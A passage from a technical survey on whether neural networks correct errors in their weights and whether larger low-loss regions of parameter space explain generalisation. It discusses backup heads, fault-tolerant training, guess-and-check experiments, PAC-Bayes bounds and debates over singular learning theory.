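Cancellation of this kind can look like protection without providing any. Suppose an early component contributes 10 logits and a later one subtracts 70% of that contribution, leaving 3. Removing the early component lowers the output by only 3, so the network seems to have repaired 7. But if the early component is 1% too strong, the output is also 1% too strong, just as it would be if a single component had contributed 3. Errors in the later component also affect the output, and a 1% error there changes it by 0.07 logits, compared with 0.03 for the early one.

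Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether compensation is proportional. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues gradually shifted these neurons from their normal values to their values for the opposite answer, and measured how 81 later units responded. Sixty-eight responded reliably, and their responses were nearly linear in the size of the shift. Of these, 52 opposed the neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task showed the same nearly linear response, and all seven opposed the signal.

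According to Ahmad and colleagues, these units already oppose the signal in the intact network, and removing the signal only releases that opposition. Their experiments changed activations, not weights, but if the same proportional response applies to weight errors, it can lower λ only by cancelling them exactly. Cancelling 70% of an error lets a weight vary over a range 3.3 times as wide, which saves 1.7 bits regardless of the amount of data. With true error correction, the saving grows as more data tighten the tolerance.

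### Rounding weights that are in use

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, come closer to the test we need because they change weights that the network is using. They took the ten heads in Pythia-410M that contribute most to choosing the right name and rounded their weights to 4 bits, with a deliberately poor rounding range. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit gap between the right and wrong names fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network compensated for 68% of the drop in the heads' contribution.

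Larger models compensated less. With a better rounding range, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily at the sizes in between. Part of the reason may be that the smaller model has more suppression to release, since the heads that suppress the right name subtract about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M and only 0.2 in Pythia-12B.

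This compensation isn't calibrated to restore the correct value. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads from Pythia-1B that contributed about 0.8 logits to the gap, the gap ended up 0.23 logits larger than before. When they also held the suppressing heads and the backups at their original outputs, the gap shrank by the full amount of about 0.8 logits.

Four-bit rounding also tests only one, fairly large disturbance, so it can't show how the damage depends on the disturbance's size. Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding errors. Repeating the measurement at 5, 6 and 7 bits would show whether the KL divergence falls by a factor of 4 each time or by more.

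### Codes built by hand

Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues proved that networks of unreliable neurons can compute reliably (*Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, 2022). In their model, every neuron's output is noisy and every connection sometimes fails. Using N copies reduces continuous noise only by a factor of √N, so they adapted a code from grid cells, which are neurons that represent an animal's position by where it falls within several repeating patterns of different lengths.

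A version with whole numbers shows the idea. The remainders after dividing by 3 and 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14, so the remainder after dividing by 7 is redundant. The number 8 has remainders 2, 3 and 1. If noise changes the last one to 2, the only number below 105 that fits is 23, and the error is detectable because 23 is outside the range.

If the noise is below a threshold, the construction by Zlokapa and colleagues needs on the order of N log(N/δ) neurons to compute a formula of N logic gates with an error probability of at most δ. They designed these networks by hand, so the proof shows that such networks exist but not that training finds them.

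Error correction also appears in theories of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Reading one feature therefore picks up interference from the others. In 400 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 0.05, so ten active features add interference of about 0.16 to the reading of an eleventh. If active features read 1 and inactive ones 0 without interference, then interference pushes an inactive feature above a threshold of 0.5 only 0.08% of the time. In 2024, Kaarel Hänni, Dmitry Vaintrob and colleagues designed error-correcting layers that keep interference from building up in deep networks.

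A threshold of this kind also filters out noise from small weight errors, but interference already uses up part of the margin. If weight errors added as much noise as the interference does, the chance of a mistake would rise to 1.3%. Storing more features in the same number of neurons could therefore make the network less tolerant of weight errors.

### Evolution and training under noise

*Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2023; published in *PRX Life* in 2026) studies small networks that evolve in the presence of noise. Each node is 0 or 1. At every step, a table sets its next value from the current values of a few nodes, and noise then flips the result with a probability of about 1%. In one task, the network receives two bits and must later output 1 only if both were 1. The tables and connections mutate at random, and the networks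 with the fewest errors survive.

The experiments covered 150 populations on each of two tasks. More than 80% of the evolved networks made errors less often than a single node, and the median network made nearly ten times fewer errors. A typical network represented the two possible answers by patterns that differed in almost every node. After a random flip, the network returned to the right pattern within a step or two.

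Each mutation moves a network to a neighbouring parameter setting, so the number of harmless mutations is a crude measure of local volume. Most single mutations broke the networks without a code, but only a small percentage broke the networks with one. Networks with a code kept working after three successive changes to their tables as often as the others did after one.

However, McCourt and colleagues tested the mutated networks without noise. Under those conditions, a network that quickly settles into one of two patterns uses only a few of its table entries, so some of the harmless mutations may have changed entries that were unused during the test.

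Training by gradient descent can also include noise. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Suppose a network adds up equal contributions and dropout removes each with 10% probability. The total typically varies by 33% with one contribution and by 3.3% with 100, so dropout favors spreading a computation over many parts. But Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported self-repair in 2023 in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

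Spreading a computation across many weights doesn't by itself correct small errors, since λ is ½ for a sum of any number of weights. Training with noise on the weights, as Hinton and van Camp did, is more directly connected to volume. If random changes to the weights cause an average KL divergence of 0.005 nats, at least half of the changed settings have a divergence of at most 0.01 nats, because the divergence is never negative.

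In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) applied this kind of training to transformers with 8 million to 930 million weights. Each time a network ran, they set random blocks of four numbers to zero in its matrix multiplications, with fault rates of up to 20%. They then calculated how large a fault-free network would have to be to predict text equally well. Dividing that size by the actual size gives the fraction of the network's capacity that survives the faults.

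This fraction first fell as the networks grew and then recovered. They would expect it to keep falling towards zero if the networks used simple repetition, so they infer that the networks learn "good" codes, in which redundancy takes up a fixed share of the network at any size. The evidence is indirect because they didn't look for a code in the weights or activations. A larger network also averages over more independent faults, which may explain some of the recovery. The curves describe networks with unlimited training data, but the six largest architectures received at most 20 tokens per weight.

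Networks trained without faults were much more fragile. At high enough fault rates, more training data could make their predictions worse. McCourt and colleagues connect this fragility to earlier findings that ordinary language models depend on a few exceptionally large weights, each a single point of failure.

### From a Bayesian preference to gradient training

None of these studies measured λ, and only the evolved networks have anything resembling a measurement of local volume.

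| Candidate | Origin | Disturbance | Measure of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | Ordinary training | Removal of heads | None |
| Units that oppose a signal | Ordinary training | Shifts in one or two neurons | None |
| Heads that choose a name | Ordinary training | Rounding to 4 bits | None |
| Grid-code networks | Design by hand | Noisy neurons and failed connections | None |
| Layers that remove interference | Design by hand | Overlap between features | None |
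| Small binary networks | Evolution under noise | Flipped nodes and mutations | Share of harmless mutations |
| Fault-trained transformers | Gradient training with faults | Deleted blocks of numbers | None |

Murfet wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether neural network training favors error correction the way Bayesian learning does. The experiments with noise don't answer this question, because when faults occur during training, a redundant network has a lower loss than a fragile one. Gradient descent can therefore find the redundant network even if it doesn't favor volume.

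Without added noise, the gradient is zero once the loss reaches its minimum, so it then does not push training towards a redundant solution. The randomness of training on small batches might still favour redundant solutions if training reaches each solution with probability proportional to its volume.

McCourt and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, in which evolving networks with an error-correcting code can accumulate more mutations without failing and so can search further for improvements. They expect the same of other adaptive processes, including learning, but say the mechanism needs noise to start.

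Redundancy can also arise for reasons unrelated to robustness. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied attention heads that copy labels from earlier examples, and found that several do the same job and their effects add. The paper proposes that later heads form to reduce the loss that remains after earlier ones have formed. Its tests only partially supported this, since the heads did not emerge in the order that the simplest version of the hypothesis predicted.

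*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked one attention head while GPT-2 trained further on the name task. The network's compensation for removing that head grew steadily and then changed abruptly. Gradient training can therefore strengthen self-repair, but the result covers only one head and the removal of its whole output.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would compare networks that use the same number of weights and have the same loss, but differ in redundancy. The losses would match on a small task that every network can solve perfectly. One group could compute the answer in three separate ways and take a vote with a threshold. The other could use its weights for a single longer computation in which every part has to be right.

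Removing parts of a network one at a time can undercount the weights in use. If a network votes among three routes, removing any one leaves the output unchanged, so all three can appear unused. Gong and colleagues avoid this problem for attention heads by measuring how much more a head matters after other heads are removed, and the same approach could work for groups of weights.

We could then make random changes of several sizes to the weights and measure the local volume by sampling at several temperatures. If error correction works in networks as it does in Murfet's programs, the redundant group should have a larger volume at tight tolerances and a smaller λ. Disabling one of the three routes should remove most of this advantage.

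The next step would be to train many networks on the same task from random starting points, without dropout or other added noise, and count how often redundant solutions appear. That frequency could be compared with the frequency under a Bayesian sampler applied to the same architecture. If the sampler usually found redundant solutions and gradient training rarely did, we could not infer what gradient training finds from what the sampler finds.

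A simpler test is already possible for large networks, because McCourt and colleagues have published the weights of their transformers. We could shrink random blocks of weights by 1%, 2% and 4% instead of setting them to zero. If the KL divergence roughly quadruples each time the shrinkage doubles, the networks tolerate faults without correcting small errors in their weights.

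## Does training favour larger good regions, and do they generalise better?

Volume can explain why trained networks do well on new data only if settings in large good regions tend to generalise well and training tends to end in those regions. Either claim could be true without the other. Fan and colleagues call the first the flat minima hypothesis and the second the volume hypothesis.

### From fewer bits to lower error

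Suppose a learner draws random settings from the prior until one fits all the training examples. If the good settings take b bits to locate, the learner needs about 2^b draws, so in effect it chooses among 2^b candidates. A candidate that gets 10% of new examples wrong has a chance of 0.9^1000, or about 2^−152, of fitting 1,000 training examples by luck. Such a fit is very unlikely among 2^100 candidates, but almost certain among 2^200 if most of them are this bad. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces this argument to two papers from 2024, one of them by Berchenko.

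PAC-Bayes bounds make the argument precise for any distribution over settings. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((D(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

- The test and training errors are the average fractions of examples that a network drawn at random from Q gets wrong.
- P is the prior, which must be fixed before seeing the training data. Q can depend on the data.
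- D(Q‖P) is the KL divergence between them in nats, the same quantity as the net cost in bits-back coding.
- n is the number of training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the test examples.
- δ is the chance of a training set so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

If Q is the prior restricted to a good region that takes b bits to locate, D(Q‖P) is 0.69b. With 10,000 examples, b = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.19, so the test error exceeds the training error by at most 19 percentage points. If every setting in the region classifies all the training examples correctly, a sharper version of the bound limits the test error to 6.8%. This limit rises to 13% for a region that takes 2,000 bits to locate.

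Like Bushnaq's bound on total prediction error, this bound gives a useful guarantee only when b is small compared with n. With 50,000 training images in ten classes, even the sharper version can't guarantee better than random guessing unless the region takes fewer than about 166,000 bits to locate. Scherlis and Belrose estimate millions of bits for their image classifier. Other researchers have computed useful bounds for networks with more weights than examples, but they chose Q to make the bound small.

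The bound guarantees a low test error only when the region that fits the data is large, but a small region may still generalise well.

### What the volume hypothesis claims

The strongest form of the volume hypothesis is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at a setting w would then be proportional to P(w) exp(−L(w)), where L is the total loss on the training data in nats. If two regions had the same loss, the probability of training ending in each would be proportional to its prior volume.

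Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and illustrate why with a quadratic loss. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along one weight and 4 along another, and both weights start from a standard Gaussian. Gradient descent with small steps shrinks the first weight by a factor of e^t and the second by e^(4t), where t is the training time. At t = 2, the first weight is typically about 400 times as large as the second. In a Bayesian posterior with plenty of data, the ratio would be only 2, because the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature.

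Adding equal noise in every direction would eventually produce the posterior. The Langevin sampler used to estimate λ works this way, but exploring a large network's whole loss landscape like this would take unrealistically long. The noise in ordinary training comes from the random choice of examples and is stronger in steep directions, so it doesn't produce the posterior.

These failures concern where training ends within a region. A weaker hypothesis is that volume decides only between regions, so that the chance of ending in one is proportional to its prior volume. Scherlis and Belrose also give a looser version. For two regions A and B with similarly low loss, they write

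log (chance of A / chance of B) = log (volume of A / volume of B) + log (density in A / density in B).

The density is how much more often training ends at a setting than random initialisation would draw it, averaged over the region. The looser hypothesis requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term. If A takes 1,000 bits to locate and B takes 1,100, training reaches B more often only if the density in B is more than 2^100 times that in A. Density ratios can also be enormous in high dimensions, because small differences in density for each weight multiply.

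### Guessing until the network fits

The "guess and check" method draws parameter settings from the prior until one fits the training data. The result is equivalent to a single draw from the prior restricted to settings that fit, so it shows what volume alone would produce. In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found this way generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues had argued in 2021 that gradient training is approximately a Bayesian sampler whose prior is the distribution of functions computed by randomly initialised networks.

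Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, dispute both results. They point out that the approximation used by Mingard and colleagues requires infinitely wide networks, and attribute the match Chiang and colleagues found to a poor choice of initial weights. They collected 2,000 small networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the initial weights Chiang and colleagues used, gradient training averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With standard initial weights, gradient training reached 96.3%, while guessing was unaffected.

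Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stops before improving the solution. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which digit a ReLU network picks.

Peleg and Hein conclude that, among the functions that fit the training data, those that generalise best occupy a small volume of parameter space. Widening the networks helped gradient training but barely affected guessing, while deepening them harmed both to a similar extent. They could test only very small training sets because a random function fits 16 two-class labels about once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion.

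Pakman and colleagues got further by restricting the weights to +1 and −1 and estimating how many settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the settings and penalises a combination each time it visits, which makes it less likely to return. Eventually it visits all combinations about equally often, and the accumulated penalties can be used to estimate how many settings each combination contains. The longest run took 645 hours.

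The table gives test accuracies for their basic network of about 76,000 weights on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). "Random fit" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image.

| Data | Training images | Random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
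| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three networks, though for a deeper network on digits it grew between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient training matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as the data grow. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that with larger training sets, typical settings with a low training loss often generalise at least as well as trained networks.

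The trend is less clear if we compare the number of mistakes instead of the gap in percentage points. With 30 training images of digits, a random fit made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So the gap on digits shrinks partly because both methods approach 100% accuracy. The experiments also don't show whether networks with continuous weights behave the same way.

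Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that whether guess and check (drawing random settings until one fits the data) generalises depends on the architecture. They studied networks that reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements by representing it as a product of other matrices. As the network becomes wider, guess and check eventually does no better than a random setting chosen without looking at the data. This happens because the entries of the product become almost independent under the prior, so the measured ones carry almost no information about the rest. Earlier work shows that gradient descent can still generalise well in these wide networks.

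Depth has the opposite effect. For a linear network with a suitably normalised Gaussian prior, Alexander and colleagues prove that guessing becomes perfect as the number of layers grows. This is plausibly because the product of many random matrices is close to a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, so a deep network's prior already favours the simple matrices the task requires.

### Networks trained to generalise badly

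Huang and colleagues tested the link between volume and generalisation by deliberately producing networks that generalise badly. They rewarded wrong answers on extra examples, and the resulting "poisoned" networks had far smaller good regions than normal ones.

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the experiment with their image classifier, measuring the KL region instead of the loss region. The poisoned network again had the smaller volume, whether they measured it on new images or on the clean training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern on digits, even when the wrongly labelled examples amounted to only about 3% of the original training set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a few lightly poisoned networks were exceptions.

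Description length predicts this result. Memorising random wrong labels for 180 images, each chosen from nine possibilities, takes about 570 bits that an ordinary network doesn't need. The experiments show that volume can detect this kind of memorisation, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because ordinary training never rewards the poisoned answers and its solutions may differ in other ways.

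For much of training, the poisoned classifier's volume was larger than the normal network's. It became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, around the time the loss on ordinary new images and the loss on the poisoned examples diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning at first simply slowed learning. The volume for the language model Pythia 31M also fell throughout training, with a rapid drop followed by a smooth decline.

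An untrained network can therefore have a much larger volume than a trained one, yet be useless. Volume can help predict generalisation only among networks that already fit the training data, and Fan and colleagues found counterexamples even among these.

### Smaller regions that generalise better

Fan and colleagues trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 handwritten digits, then measured the size of each network's good region using the loss on the same 60 images. Every network had low loss on those images. The network trained on 60 images had the largest region and the worst test accuracy. In their main series, test accuracy was 67.5% with 60 training images and 97.7% with all 60,000.

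The same happened on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 19.7% to 52.8% for a simple network and from 23.0% to 75.5% for a convolutional one. Errors in the ray method are unlikely to explain this, because the networks trained on less data also had wider regions by most other measures, such as the average distance at which the loss crosses the threshold.

These results support the volume hypothesis but contradict the flat minima hypothesis. Training on 60 images finds a large region, although some smaller regions generalise far better. Adding more images shrinks or eliminates the large region, because some or all of its settings misclassify the new images. A region that was comparatively small is then the largest one left, and training finds it.

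But most small regions generalise badly, as the poisoned networks show, so searching for them would not be a good strategy. Among solutions that different optimisers find on the same data, those in larger regions still tend to be more accurate. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the highest loss in a neighbourhood of the current setting, increased both volume and test accuracy in these experiments. Training with smaller batches had a similar effect.

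The volume hypothesis also had exceptions. On modular arithmetic and the task of separating two intertwined spirals, the region found by training was sometimes smaller than the regions found with more data. Fan and colleagues suggest there may be many such small regions with a large combined volume. This is possible, but they measured the volumes of individual regions, not the number of regions. The differences in volume were also about as large as the variation between random starting points.

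Modular arithmetic provides another counterexample to the flat minima hypothesis. Networks can fit the training examples early but learn to answer new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose greatly and the volume of the surrounding low-loss region shrank. They cite separate compression experiments in which networks became simpler during grokking. If both findings apply to the same networks, a solution can occupy a smaller region of parameter space and still have a shorter description in some other code.

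### When a longer description is worth its cost

PAC-Bayes bounds are compatible with the results on digits because a smaller region can have a lower error bound if it fits much more data. Suppose one region takes 100 bits to locate and fits 60 images, while another takes 10,000 bits and fits 60,000. For δ = 0.05, the sharper version of the bound limits the test error to 71% for the first region and 11% for the second. The second limit is lower because the region takes 100 times as many bits to locate but fits 1,000 times as many images.

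The same trade-off appears in the total length of a two-part code. The network trained on 60 digits gets 32.5% of new ones wrong. To correct its predictions, a sender has to indicate which are wrong and supply the right digits, which takes about 1.94 bits per image, or about 116,000 bits for 60,000 images. A network that fits all 60,000 needs almost no corrections, so its total description is shorter if locating it takes less than about 116,000 extra bits. For the original 60 images, neither network needs corrections, so the extra bits would only lengthen the description.

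These measurements can't settle whether the saving outweighs the longer network description. Fan and colleagues found that, for the main digit network, the longest measured distance to the edge of the good region shrinks roughly as the number of training images to the power −0.18. From 60 to 60,000 images, that adds about 1.8 bits per weight to the network's description, or 183,000 bits for a network with 100,000 weights. At face value, this exceeds the saving, but the ray method's estimate can be off by more than a bit per weight.

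### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Even if training sampled the posterior exactly, it would generalise well only if the functions that work in the real world occupied large volumes. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory can't explain why they would. Which functions a learner tends to learn depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each parameter setting. The theory's theorems hold for almost any smooth map, including maps that give complicated functions large volumes, so by themselves they can't explain why neural networks tend to learn simple ones.

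Skalse's example is a model whose 15 parameters are multiplied together in groups to give the five coefficients of a polynomial. He claims that a complicated polynomial can have a lower learning coefficient λ than a simple one that fits the same data. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the squared error between a product of weights and its target has λ = ½ whether the target is zero or not. If the inputs are varied enough to determine the polynomial, every polynomial in the model therefore has λ = 5/2. Their volumes then differ only through the multiplicity, which has a much smaller effect than λ.

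The example is easy to repair, though. Suppose the coefficient of x⁴ is 1 + w³. If its correct value is 1, the loss near w = 0 is proportional to w⁶, and λ is ⅙. If its correct value is 0, the solution is w = −1, where the loss is quadratic and λ is ½. The function with the x⁴ term therefore has the flatter minimum, but only because of how w maps to the coefficient.

Murfet agreed that such models exist. He explained that λ measures how complex a distribution is to represent within a particular model, not how simple the function is in itself. He then distinguished two questions, how models with too many parameters can generalise at all and why neural networks do so on real data. In his view, singular learning theory comes close to answering the first, apart from problems such as its reliance on very large data sets. He conceded that it is far from answering the second, and Skalse said this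 was exactly his criticism.

Murfet maintained that the theory still makes the problem more tractable. The average loss on new data, for a setting drawn from the posterior, is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the lowest achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much predictions vary across the posterior. If λ + ν is 100, a learner with 10,000 examples loses 0.01 nats per example compared with the best setting. The remaining problem is to explain why L₀, λ and ν are all small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction is not trivial but thought that studying the parameter-function map directly would be more productive.

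Another reply in the discussion objected to treating λ as a measure of large volume, because the total size of a region affects only a bounded term in the free energy, while λ determines how much the free energy rises with each further gain in precision. This is correct in the limit of unlimited data, but at realistic data sizes the bounded term can decide the outcome, as in the earlier example with a million curved directions.

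Skalse's own explanation also depends on volume. He argues that the chance of drawing a function at random falls exponentially with its complexity, and that gradient training is roughly equivalent to random sampling among the parameter settings that fit the training data. Peleg and Hein's later results are evidence against that equivalence, at least for small training sets.

The claim about complexity is also incomplete. A commenter pointed out that a simple parameter-function map can't give a very complicated function a large volume, because a large volume makes a function short to describe, as in Bushnaq's first conjecture. But this applies to polynomials as well as neural networks, and it doesn't guarantee that simple functions have large volumes. Bushnaq's second conjecture, that functions with short programs occupy large shares of the weight settings, would guarantee that they do for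 suitable architectures, but nobody has proved it.

Another commenter gave a partial answer. If a network with three hidden units generates the data and the learner has four, the spare unit creates extra ways to change the weights without affecting the output, so λ is lower than if the data had required all four units. Skalse asked whether this simply assumes that neural networks' biases match people's expectations about the world. The commenter replied that it instead assumes that smaller networks better match the process that generates real data. A theorem about parameter space alone cannot establish this assumption.

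Pakman and colleagues make a related criticism of the volume hypothesis, calling volume as a foundation "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a setting generalises well depends on the test data, so the training set alone doesn't determine which regions are good. They prefer to start from the prior's bias towards simple functions, which we can define without test data. They then treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of that bias when the task is simple.
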